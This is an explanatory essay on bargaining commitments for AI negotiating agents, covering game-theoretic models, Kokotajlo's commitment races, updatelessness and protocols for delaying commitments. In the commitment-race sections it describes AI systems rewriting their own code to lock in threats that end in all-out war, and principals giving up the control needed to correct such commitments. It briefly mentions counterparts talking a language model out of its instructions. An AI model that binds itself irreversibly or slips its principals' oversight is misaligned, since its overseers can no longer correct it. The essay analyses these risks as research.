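Even commitments that rarely hold can affect the terms of a deal. In 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, promised not to back down on pensions or labour rules. Two months later he accepted an 86-billion-euro rescue package that crossed almost all his red lines. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why anyone would announce positions that few observers believe. In his model, each attempt to commit has only a small probability of binding the party that makes it, and the counterpart cannot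 see whether it has. Parties that are free to compromise settle somewhere between their two proposals.

An unbound buyer may get a better price by insisting on its own proposal, but if the seller is bound, there will be no sale. Since the seller is unlikely to be bound, the buyer will compromise only if it has to give up very little, and this keeps the two proposals close together. Suppose each party in the machine sale has a 5% chance of being bound, and they split any difference equally. The seller then proposes 152.50 and the buyer 147.50. They usually settle at 150, but in one negotiation in 400 both are bound and the sale fails.

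The party more likely to be bound gets a better price. As both probabilities approach zero, the split still depends on their relative size. A seller three times as likely to be bound as the buyer gets three quarters of the surplus, assuming that both parties care only about their average gain. Tatur points out that the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen cannot show this effect because they fix in advance what two unbound parties would agree on.

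The risk also depends on how long commitments last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both parties can bind themselves for one round at a time, as principals do when they give their agents new limits before each meeting. The parties take turns making proposals, and committing to a larger share costs slightly more. If each round of delay shrinks the surplus by 10%, the party that proposes first in a long negotiation gets about 53% without commitments and about 47% with them. The proposer gains nothing by binding itself, because it can offer whatever the other party has committed to and keep the rest. The other party knows this and commits to the largest share the proposer would give up to avoid another round. The two therefore agree immediately, without conflicting commitments.

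Longer commitments that expire at unpredictable times produce delay instead. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the parties begin with incompatible commitments and wait for one to lapse. According to Miettinen, this fits Kiefer's study of American labour disputes, which found that a strike was about as likely to end in one week as in any other, however long it had lasted. But Fenn and Rickman found that health insurance claims in Britain became more likely to settle as time passed, which the model does not predict.

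### What people do when both can commit

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested how people use these tactics. A proposer and a responder had to divide 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit beforehand. Most responders insisted on about half the money, although a purely selfish one should have insisted on 10 euros. In another version, both could commit at the same time. Proposers did so even though they had nothing to gain, and both sides again mostly chose an equal split. In the later rounds, almost every pair reached a deal, whereas without commitments a fair number failed.

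This is much better than the 64% clash rate in the calculation above. But the participants knew how much there was to divide, so an equal split was easy to find. If two agents have private reservation prices, each may think a different price is fair. Commitments in the experiment also never failed, whereas in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model the chance of failure leads both parties to gamble on overreaching. A dissertation by Giwa found results in line with that model. And in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders did not change their commitments when they learned what the proposer had committed to, so they could not be relied on to avoid a clash.

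### Estimates a designer needs

The two sides' commitments will seldom be equally reliable. Suppose the seller's attempt to commit succeeds with probability a and the buyer's with probability b. If both attempt to take everything, the seller's expected share is (1 + a)(1 − b)/2, by the same steps as before, and they clash with probability ab. With both probabilities at 0.8, each side gains 18 on average. If the seller's designer raises a to 0.9, the seller's gain rises to 19, the buyer's falls to 9, and clashes rise from 64% to 72%. But if the buyer has no way to commit, raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the seller's gain from 90 to 95 without causing any clashes. So a designer may gain more from finding out how reliably the counterpart can commit than from making its own agent's commitment more reliable.

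To estimate the success probability, the designer has to consider every way the commitment could fail. The principal may be able to override the agent, a court may refuse to enforce a penalty, or the counterpart may talk a language model out of its instructions. The designer can run trial negotiations to estimate how likely the last of these is. The designer also needs to know whether the same event could release both sides from their commitments.

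The designer should estimate how the penalty for retreating depends on the size of the concession. A flat penalty of 80 and a penalty of 1 for each unit conceded can both keep an agent from giving way, but only the second makes a moderate demand safer than an extreme one. The designer should also estimate how long each commitment will last compared with how long a deal can wait. If a commitment expires overnight and the machine can be sold next week, a clash delays the sale by a few days. If the buyer needs the machine tomorrow, the parties lose the whole surplus unless they have arranged a fallback.

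It is harder to estimate whether the counterpart will use the commitments available to it. But if both principals rent their agents from the same company, each should probably assume that the other has been offered the same commitment option and is considering the same demand.

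## Deciding whether to commit early or learn first

A buyer can study the seller's agent before committing, to get better estimates. But the buyer's agent may then learn that the seller has already locked its price at 180, in which case the buyer's agent does best to pay. The buyer might have done better to lock its own agent at 120 while it still knew very little about the seller.

### The commitment race

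Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the temptation to commit early could lead advanced AI systems to bind themselves far too soon. His argument concerns consequentialists, which he defines more narrowly than usual as agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. He calls such an agent a coward because it gives in to a credible demand whenever it expects to do better by giving in than by resisting, and a bully because it makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in without retaliating. When two of these agents bargain, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. So each wants to commit as soon as possible, although both would gain from learning more before either commits.

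Concern for reputation can make an agent less willing to give in. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect more bullying tomorrow, so even a purely consequentialist child may resist. Kokotajlo thinks reputational effects usually dominate when the stakes are low. They matter less to a buyer making one large purchase from a seller it will never meet again.

Which agent commits "first" depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in clock time. As with Schelling's crossing letters, an earlier lock gives no advantage if the other side has not heard of it. A later lock can even count as first. Suppose that on Monday the seller's agent reads the buyer's code and works out that the buyer will lock at 120 on Wednesday. The seller's best plan is then to accept 120, even though it could lock its own price on Monday. An agent can therefore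 lose the advantage of being able to lock earlier by working out what its counterpart will do.

In Kokotajlo's example of how a race could end badly, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying differently. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

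In the machine sale, both rules give a price of 150, but they differ if the buyer has only 160 to spend. The seller can then gain at most 60, while the buyer could still gain 100. The Nash price is still 150, because that price maximizes the product of the two gains (50 × 50). The Kalai–Smorodinsky price is 137.50, at which the seller gains 37.50 and the buyer 62.50, each 62.5% of the most they could gain. Both rules are reasonable ideas of fairness, but if the seller's agent refuses anything below 150 and the buyer's agent refuses anything above 137.50, they will never trade.

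Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may not foresee this problem in time to choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit acts early, before the agent has done the thinking that would make it wise. He compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or end the game and take the larger share. Both gain by letting it grow for a long time, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

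He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people cannot bind themselves for life whenever they like, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. Principals then have a reason to give up the control they would need to correct a mistaken commitment.

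Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to make that commitment binding, it could have gone very badly.

### A timing game

A simple game shows how much agents could lose by racing to commit. Two agents divide a surplus of 100. Each can either lock in a demand d greater than 50 or study the other agent first. An agent that studies will discover any locked-in demand and accept the remaining 100 − d. If both study, they split the surplus equally.

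| | Buyer's agent locks | Buyer's agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent locks** | 0, 0 | d, 100 − d |
| **Seller's agent studies** | 100 − d, d | 50, 50 |

Suppose the buyer's agent locks with probability p. The seller's agent expects (1 − p)d from locking and p(100 − d) + (1 − p)50 from studying. These expected payoffs are equal when p = (d − 50)/50, and each agent locks with this probability in equilibrium. A demand of d = 80 gives the same figures as the crossing letters.

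| Demand | Each agent locks | Both lock and clash | Average gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

In two other equilibria, one agent always locks and the other always studies. The agents never clash in these, but two strangers have no obvious way to decide who should do which.

How much agents lose by racing depends heavily on the size of the demands they can lock. At 60, each loses only 2, so a marketplace that capped locked demands at 60 would prevent most of the damage without slowing anyone down.

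Besides telling an agent whether the other has locked, studying may also prevent mistakes. Suppose an agent that locks a demand of 80 without studying has a 30% chance of having misjudged the other side's reservation price so badly that no sale is possible. If the other agent studies, the one that locks still expects 0.7 × 80 = 56, which is more than the 50 it would get by studying too. The other agent expects only 0.7 × 20 = 14, so together they lose 30 of the surplus on average. Locking without studying is still the better choice for the first agent unless the chance of such a mistake exceeds 37.5%.

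The percentages in the table also assume that each agent correctly estimates how often the other locks. DiGiovanni (2026) deliberately drops this assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. At a demand of 90, locking is better whenever the other agent locks less than 80% of the time. If each agent wrongly believes the other locks half the time, both will lock and clash. Agents meeting for the first time could easily make this mistake, so the equilibrium figures may be too optimistic.

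In DiGiovanni's model, agents also choose what to find out before they bargain, so an agent can make itself unreachable. Schelling thought this could help. The agent might visibly block news of locks until it can prove that it will follow some sophisticated bargaining program. But this is risky, because the counterpart may do the same.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some decision theorists hope to avoid the race by designing updateless agents. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy once, using its prior, the probabilities it held before learning anything about the case at hand. It then follows that policy, even if it has since learned that a different action would serve it better. An ordinary agent recalculates its best action whenever it learns something new. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

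Suppose the seller's agent in the game of Chicken may face either of two types of buyer's agent. A calculating buyer predicts the seller's policy and chooses the most profitable response. A stubborn buyer holds at 120 whatever the seller does. If the seller's policy is always to hold, a calculating buyer yields and the seller gets 80, but the seller gets nothing from a stubborn buyer. If its policy is to yield to any buyer that holds, both types hold and the seller gets 20. Always holding is the better policy if the chance of meeting a stubborn buyer is below 75%.

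An updateless seller's agent that puts this chance at 30% will therefore adopt a policy of holding. If it then sees the buyer's agent hold, it can infer that the buyer is stubborn and that yielding would bring 20, but it holds anyway and gets nothing. An ordinary agent would yield and take the 20, but a calculating buyer would foresee this and hold too.

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents still have to choose between bargaining power and learning. An agent gains bargaining power by acting the same way whatever its counterpart does, but it has to respond to the counterpart to avoid clashes. An updateless agent makes this choice from its prior, when it knows least. Suppose the buyer's agent is updateless too, and each agent puts the chance that the other is stubborn at 30%. Each expects to gain 56 by holding, so both hold and get nothing.

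Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long worked on decision theory, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn anything and still act as its past self would have wanted, so it keeps the benefits of having committed. Soto agreed that such an agent does not need to avoid learning, and said he had exaggerated the point for illustration. He replied that the difficulty is deciding which facts the agent's actions should depend on. No rule for this works whatever the agent believes, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

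One reader suggested a compromise in which an agent would let its actions depend on the results of its own reasoning but remain updateless about what it observes. Thinking carefully would then never put it at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that every other agent would accept this limit, since some might gain by exploiting those that did, but he thought most deliberation was probably safe in practice.

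Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would remove the problem. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but no better at beating a copy of itself. Better bargainers may find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share. Perhaps the ability to cooperate grows faster, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Refusing unfair demands at random

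An agent can discourage unfair demands without refusing them every time. Yudkowsky has described a rule in which the agent accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side does not benefit from making it. Readers debated this rule in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* (2026).

Suppose the buyer's agent regards an equal split as fair and the seller demands 80 out of 100. The buyer's agent accepts with a probability slightly below 50/80, or 62.5%. The seller then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 50. The buyer also does worse under this rule, gaining about 12.50 on average, compared with 20 if it always gave in, and more than a third of these sales fail.

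| Seller demands | Buyer accepts slightly less than | Buyer's average gain | Buyer's gain if it always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 40 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 20 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 10 |

Each seller that asks for 50 instead of 80 raises the buyer's gain from 12.50 to 50. The rule is therefore worth this cost if more than one in five of the sellers that would have demanded 80 without it ask for 50 instead.

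In the timing game, if both agents were known to follow the rule, neither would have a reason to race to commit first. An agent that locked a demand of 80 would expect just under 50 if the other studied and nothing if the other locked. It would do better to study in either case.

But the rule is itself a commitment. Once the seller has locked its demand, the buyer's agent could gain 7.50 on average by dropping the rule and accepting. The rule also has no effect on a seller that locked its demand without knowing about the rule. As one participant in the debate pointed out, turning down $2 from someone who cannot predict your response just costs you $2. So the buyer has to adopt the rule early and make it known, which may lead agents to race to establish their rules first.

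The rule also protects an unreasonable demand as effectively as a reasonable one, because it does not determine what is fair. Suppose the seller's agent regards 80 for itself as fair, and the buyer offers an equal split. If the seller's agent accepts slightly less than 40% of the time, the buyer expects just under 20, so it does better by conceding the 80 and keeping 20.

For this reason, the person who opened the debate wondered whether refusing unfair offers is a threat. A player who says "offer me less than half and we both get nothing" threatens to hurt both sides only because it expects the threat to work. Some participants answered that a refusal is not a threat if it defends a division that the wider culture accepts as fair. Another doubted that this division could be worked out from the numbers in a game. If two people are dividing apples, one can claim that each apple is worth twice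 as much to him because he is hungrier, and nothing in the game shows whether this should count.

Random refusal still greatly reduces the losses from honest disagreements. The agent for the buyer with 160 to spend thinks the seller should gain 37.50, while the seller's agent demands 50. If the buyer's agent accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, the seller has no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair. About a quarter of such sales would fail, whereas two agents bound to insist on their own prices would lose all of them.

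### Making every commitment wait

The boomerang protocol would give agents time to discover a clash before their commitments bind them. It needs a registry, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, that everyone trusts to record when each commitment arrives. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. A party publishes its commitment, which does not yet bind it. The waiting period is the same length for everyone.
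2. Before the period ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It opens the decision afterwards.
3. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so a party that tells its counterpart "I will definitely keep this" risks losing it.
4. A party whose waiting period ends later may make its decision depend on what the earlier party decides.

Suppose the seller publishes a price of 180 at noon, and the buyer, who has not seen it, publishes 120 one second later. The buyer can submit a decision to withdraw its price if the seller keeps its own. If the seller keeps its price, they trade at 180, and the buyer gains 20 instead of nothing. An additional rule lets the buyer propose a better arrangement during the wait and lets the seller make its decision depend on that proposal. They could then replace a price chosen in haste with terms that both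 prefer.

The protocol reduces the losses from racing, but agents still have a reason to race. In the timing game with demands of 80, if the later party always withdraws, an agent does better by publishing a demand at once than by studying, whatever the other agent does. If both publish at once and each is equally likely to be first, each gains 50 on average, without any clashes. But a seller with a faster connection could be first every time and gain 80. It could also demand 99, although the buyer might then prefer to keep its own commitment and lose the sale.

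A party may also keep a clashing commitment to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. It could get around the sealed decisions by announcing its decision and asking a trusted intermediary to submit it. Parties can still bind themselves outside the registry, so the protocol works only if most of them find it much easier to commit inside it. Parties that can already commit quickly have little reason to join.

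### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may be unaware of some possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that the agent should be able to revise its commitment when it becomes aware of one it had missed. The agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it now knows to be possible, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. Unlike in ordinary updating, it does not treat the counterpart's behaviour as evidence about which possibility is true.

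They illustrate this with a version of Chicken. A driver named Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves alone. She believes the other driver can predict her policy, so she decides never to swerve and expects the other driver to give way. When the other driver keeps going, it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. If she should have given this possibility a probability above 10% from the start, her revised policy is to swerve, and she loses 1 rather than 10.

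The threshold in the machine sale was much higher, at 75%, because a seller that holds against a stubborn buyer misses out on a gain of only 20. An agent that could lose far more by clashing should revise its commitment much more readily.

However, a driver who can predict Alice's reasoning could keep going just to make her think of stubborn drivers. She would then swerve for someone who would have given way if she had been unable to revise her policy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always be the best under the revised prior and always resist this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property and accept that their agent will sometimes be exploited.

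This preference seems reasonable when a clash would be very costly, but it gives counterparts a way to influence the agent. A counterpart that cannot argue a seller's agent out of a price of 180 may still raise a possibility that the agent's designer overlooked. A policy that never changes is also easier for others to predict, so an agent may have a strategic reason to stop being open-minded.

### Whether capable AI would avoid the race

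The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI would not need to hurry, because an agent is in danger only when it learns what the other side has committed to. The AI could think for as long as it liked without looking at the other side's commitments, commit to a reasonable demand, and only then look. Both sides would know that threats made before this point could have no effect.

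Two agents that commit without looking might still ask for slightly too much, so the post suggests mild punishments. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. The punishments reduce each agent's share to 49%, then 48%, then 47.5%, until it settles at 47%. The agents lose 6% of the pie when their demands exceed it by 2%, which is far better than losing it all.

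However, the method depends on the demands being close to compatible. By the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each agent with 20%, and two demands of 67% would leave them with nothing. The post relies on superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands accurately, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainers could both reason well and still disagree about what was reasonable.

The post's author had two doubts within days. The first was that an agent, while deciding what to commit to, might accidentally imagine its counterpart accurately and so be influenced after all. The second, possibly fatal, was that an agent could give itself permission to yield to any counterpart that had locked its demand before it could have known about this permission. If many agents reasoned this way, those that locked large demands without thinking would do best, and the race would begin again. This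 could happen even though the permission seems harmless, since it rewards only counterparts that could not have been trying to exploit it. The author still thought the mild punishments could keep a small overlap from ending in disaster.

Today's commercial agents usually have less time than the argument assumes. A buyer who needs a machine this week can only briefly keep their agent from looking at offers, and the seller can include proof of its commitment in its first message.

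### Committing to part of a policy

In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can make a partial commitment early, such as never accepting less than half of the surplus, and choose the rest of its bargaining program after learning more. It can also commit to a procedure for making later decisions, for example by handing them to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.

Two agents that each insist on at least half can still trade if they define half the same way. If the buyer has only 160 to spend, a seller's agent that uses the Nash solution may insist on a gain of 50, while a buyer's agent that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution insists on 62.50. These minimums add up to 112.50, which is more than the surplus, so they can't both be met. Each agent would be safer if it first committed only to rejecting extreme demands, such as any that left it less than 20, and waited to see how the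 other measured fairness.

An early commitment can also rule out later improvements. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that prevent safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how all parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. A seller's agent bound to "180 or no sale, and no change to this rule" would have to reject such a change even if both principals wanted it. If the rule had fixed only the price, the principals could still agree on what their agents should do if they clashed.

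## Deciding how long to hold firm when the other side's limits are unknown

In most of the examples so far, each agent knew the other side's reservation price. In a real negotiation, an agent usually has to guess it. For example, a seller might have no use for an item and accept any price above 0. The buyer would pay at most v, but only the buyer knows v. To the seller, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

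If the seller's agent names a price p and refuses to change it, the buyer accepts whenever their value v is at least p, which happens with probability (100 − p)/100. The seller's average gain is therefore p(100 − p)/100. This is largest at a price of 50, where the item sells half the time and the average gain is 25 for the seller and 12.5 for the buyer. If the parties always traded, they would share an average surplus of 50, so the fixed price wastes 12.5. The waste arises because buyers who value the item below 50 don't get it, even though it is worth nothing to the seller.

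### One price or several

The seller can reach some of these buyers by starting high and coming down, but may earn less than with a firm price. Suppose the agent asks for 60 and, if the buyer refuses, tosses a coin to decide whether to offer 40 or end the talks. A buyer with a value of 90 gains 30 by accepting 60, but only 25 on average by waiting. A buyer with a value of 70 gains 10 by accepting and 15 on average by waiting. Buyers with values above 80 do better to accept 60. They are a fifth of all buyers and add 12 to the seller's average earnings. The two fifths with values between 40 and 80 wait, and get the lower price half the time, which adds 8. The total is 20, compared with 25 from a firm price of 50.

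Buyers above 80 always get the item under this plan, and those between 40 and 80 get it half the time. Their chances would be the same if the seller tossed the coin beforehand to choose a firm price of either 80 or 40. A firm price of 80 would earn 16 on average and a firm price of 40 would earn 24, so the plan earns 20. Any plan for haggling is equivalent to a random choice among firm prices in this way, so on average it cannot earn more than the best of those prices would.

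Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved that a seller who meets buyers one at a time should quote each a single take-it-or-leave-it price. The result holds for any distribution of buyers' values, provided that the seller can commit to the price and the buyers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages them to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and the seller loses more from these refusals than it gains from the higher prices.

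The price can still change from one buyer to the next, even though the seller never bargains with any of them. If each new buyer costs 1 to attract, the seller should ask the last one for 50 but the one before for 62, because a refusal then leaves another chance to sell. With a very long queue, the price approaches 90. A refusal can even be a reason to raise the price, because the seller can learn about the market from it. In one of Riley and Zeckhauser's examples, the seller thinks that all buyers probably value the item at 50, but that there is a 10% chance of a different market, in which nine buyers in ten value it at 100 and the rest at 10. Attracting a buyer costs 40. The seller should first ask for just under 50. If the buyer refuses, the seller is in the second market and should ask the next buyer for just under 100.

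An agent may also learn something that the buyer cannot fake. If the seller's agent could find out from public accounts whether v was above or below 50, it would ask for 50 in the first case and 25 in the second, and earn 31.25 on average. But if it relied on the buyer's word, every buyer would claim that v was below 50. An agent can therefore hold its price against refusals and complaints while still responding to evidence that the buyer cannot fake.

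The rule against haggling has exceptions. Riley and Zeckhauser show that a seller can gain by calling back a buyer who refused earlier, which raises average revenue by about 7% in their example with two buyers. Haggling can also raise revenue when buyers are risk-averse, because a buyer who fears losing the item will accept a high first price rather than gamble on a second. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001) find in *When to Haggle* that the seller should then make an offer and, if the buyer refuses, make another with a probability below one. Haggling should work less well against a company whose agents make thousands of small purchases, since it has little reason to be risk-averse about any one of them.

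Such an offer works only if the buyer believes it may be the last. *Possibly Final Offers* describes a takeover in which the bidder firmly announced a final offer and then raised its payment in shares by another 10%. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest that a seller should announce a fixed price and lower it only when it would otherwise lose the sale, if it can get away with doing so. An agent that thousands of customers can test probably couldn't do this for long.

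### A seller that cannot stop cutting its price

When the buyer refuses 50, the seller's agent infers that v is below 50. If it can make another offer, its best firm price is now 25, and after a second refusal it would be 12.50. A buyer with a value of 70 can foresee this and refuses 50, because paying 50 today would gain it 20, while paying 25 a little later would be worth almost 45. The seller then can't infer much from the refusal, and 50 is no longer the best opening price.

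The economist Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. He conjectured that the price would fall to the cost of production "in the twinkling of an eye". *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025) explains the equivalent result for bargaining with one buyer. The two parties trade almost at once, at a price near the lowest value the buyer might place on the good, if the seller cannot commit, the talks can go on indefinitely and both parties are patient.

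Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, work out an equilibrium for the case in which values are spread evenly down to the seller's cost. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round, and let s = √(1 − δ). The seller's first price is then 100s/(1 + s), and its average gain is half of that. With values from 0 to 100, this gives the following results:

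| Seller | First price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one price | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Cannot commit, a round of delay costs 10% | 24 | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| Cannot commit, a round of delay costs 1% | 9 | 4.5 | 43.2 | 2.3 |

The power to commit doubles the seller's gain in the second row and multiplies it by more than five in the third, but it reduces the two parties' combined gain. The seller also does worse the faster it can revise its price, because the buyer loses less by waiting for the next offer. Software agents can make several offers a second, so a seller's agent with no other means of commitment might do better if its principal allowed it only one new price a day.

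This is not the only equilibrium when values go down to the seller's cost. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that Coase's conjecture can fail in that case, as Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes note. The conjecture also does badly in at least one real market. In Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a study of e-book prices that he wrote with Tim Groseclose. Publishers can change these prices quickly, and an extra copy costs very little. Yet the prices started well above cost, sales continued over many periods, and the prices did not fall steadily.

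The two economists disagree about the reason. Tabarrok thinks that firms can simply commit to a price, as they commit to many other things. Groseclose prefers a model by Board and Pycia, in which a buyer can give up on the book, borrow another from the library, and never come back. Buyers who want the book least leave first, so the seller has less reason to cut the price for those who remain. If Groseclose is right, an agent facing buyers with good alternatives may be able to keep its price up without a binding mechanism.

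### Imitating an obstinate negotiator

A seller that cannot bind its agent may still benefit if the buyer thinks the agent might be bound. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two parties that each have a small probability of being obstinate. An obstinate party always demands a fixed share α of the surplus, accepts any offer at least that good, and rejects all others. A flexible party can imitate it by making the same demand and refusing to lower it.

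If only the seller might be obstinate, the buyer gives in almost immediately. A flexible seller would keep pretending to be obstinate for as long as it expected the buyer to give in soon, so the buyer gains nothing by testing it. By the same logic, when both sides might be obstinate, the first to reveal that it is flexible ends up accepting the other's whole demand. Even a small concession would reveal this, so each side has to choose, at every moment, between holding out and giving in completely.

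In equilibrium, a party that has not yet given in does so at the constant rate

λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i)/(α_1 + α_2 − 1).

Here λ_i is the rate, per unit of time, at which counterpart j expects party i to give in. Party j could take 1 − α_i now by accepting i's demand. Its discount rate r_j measures how quickly a gain loses value for it, so j loses r_j(1 − α_i) per unit of time by waiting. The denominator is the amount by which the two demands exceed the surplus, which is also the extra share j gets if i gives in first. At the rate λ_i, j's expected gain from waiting exactly equals its loss. Party j would always wait if i gave in any faster, and would not wait at all if i gave in more slowly.

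Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine each demand 0.6 of the surplus, have a discount rate of 0.1 per period, and have a 5% chance of being obstinate. Then λ = 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 for both. The probability that a counterpart that has not given in is obstinate rises from 5% to 14% after five periods and 37% after ten. It reaches 100% at time −ln(0.05)/0.2, or about 15 periods, by which point every flexible party has given in. However, half of all standoffs end within two periods.

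A flexible party expects a share of 0.4, the same share it would have got by giving in at the start. Together the parties lose more than a fifth of the surplus. Nearly all of that loss comes from delay, because both parties are obstinate in only one negotiation in 400.

In this model, demanding more weakens a party's position. A larger demand leaves the counterpart less to gain by accepting, so the counterpart loses less by waiting. The party that would take longer to convince the other that it is obstinate has to give in at the start with enough probability to make up the difference. In the table, the buyer's demand stays at 60 out of 100 while the seller's varies, assuming a 5% chance of obstinacy for each demand.

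| Seller demands | Chance of giving in at once | Flexible seller expects | Flexible buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Buyer, 28% | 44 | 45 |
| 60 | Neither | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | Seller, 53% | 40 | 46 |

The seller would do best to imitate whichever of these types demands the least. This could change if buyers thought obstinate sellers were far more likely to demand 70 than 55, so a designer would need some idea of which rigid agents are in use.

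Abreu and Gul also show that delay vanishes as obstinacy becomes rare at a similar rate on both sides, except in special cases such as symmetric parties with few possible demands. If there are many possible demands, the split then depends on the parties' patience. For example, a seller with a discount rate of 0.05 facing a buyer with a rate of 0.1 gets about two thirds of the surplus. It hardly matters who makes offers or in what order, provided both can make them often.

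People behave somewhat like this. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, put obstinate types into a laboratory version of the model and found that participants imitated them. Some participants also made concessions in their opening demands, which the theory does not require. A deadline can change the outcome too. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, obstinate negotiators may threaten to leave the table as well as hold their demand. If one side can set such a deadline, the deal becomes efficient and that side gains bargaining power.

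A flexible agent can pass for a rigid one only if the counterpart can't tell them apart. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary chat agents, but it may not hold for programs that can disclose private information to each other. Where it holds, a company that sells a few rigid agents may make every flexible agent that sounds like them a tougher opponent and harder to outwait.

### A limit with freedom inside it

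Besides not knowing the counterpart's limits, a principal may not know, when it writes the instructions, how much a deal will be worth on the day. A factory manager might set a price limit for a new machine on Monday, and the agent might learn on Thursday that the old one has broken down. If the manager trusted the agent completely, this uncertainty would be no reason to set a limit. It is harder to decide how much freedom to give an agent that has better information but is also too keen to spend.

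Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyse this problem for someone who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend, and who does not yet know how much they will need to spend. Call this need θ, the amount spent c and the amount saved k. When planning ahead, they want to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. When the time comes, temptation will lead them to maximise θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1, so they will act as though their need were θ/β. A fixed spending plan would ignore what they learn about θ, while complete freedom would let them overspend every time.

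They find that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, or equivalently a ceiling on spending. This is because, at the top of the range of needs, temptation pushes spending beyond what any real need could justify. For example, the greatest possible need might be 150 while the tempted person spends as though it were 170. Letting the person spend more would serve no purpose, so the plan should treat all such cases alike.

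For example, suppose the need is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, and β = 0.8, so the person exaggerates every need by 25%. The best ceiling is the right amount for a need of 125. The person reaches it whenever the true need is above 100, and the average need in those cases is exactly 125. When the need is below 100, the person spends freely and somewhat too much. If β is 0.9, the best ceiling rises to the right amount for a need of 136. If β is 0.5 or less, the person should have no freedom, and spending should be fixed at the right amount for the average need of 100. How strict the limit should be therefore depends on the size of the bias relative to the uncertainty about the need.

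A simple ceiling alone is the best plan only if larger needs do not become rare too quickly. Otherwise, the planner can do better by also removing some options in the middle. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of the original analysis and showed that the best plan may even impose a wasteful penalty on the person with the greatest need. For an agent, this might mean letting it exceed the ceiling only after a pointless delay.

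Checking the agent's reasons is more attractive if it is cheap enough. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* studies a principal who can pay to verify what a biased agent knows. When verification is cheap, the best rule lets the agent choose freely below a threshold and request a check to go above it. For example, a buyer's agent could settle any deal under 160 by itself, but send the manager evidence of the breakdown before paying 175. When verification costs more, the best rule may require it only for choices in the middle of the range.

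The analogy with bargaining is loose, partly because the saver has no counterpart. A seller who learns of the 160 ceiling may ask for 160, even if the buyer's agent could otherwise have bought the machine for 140. The ceiling might instead help the buyer, as the house buyer's bet did, if the seller would otherwise have asked for more. The saving model covers neither effect. The saver's information also comes from their own circumstances, whereas much of an agent's information comes from a counterpart that wants to influence what it believes.

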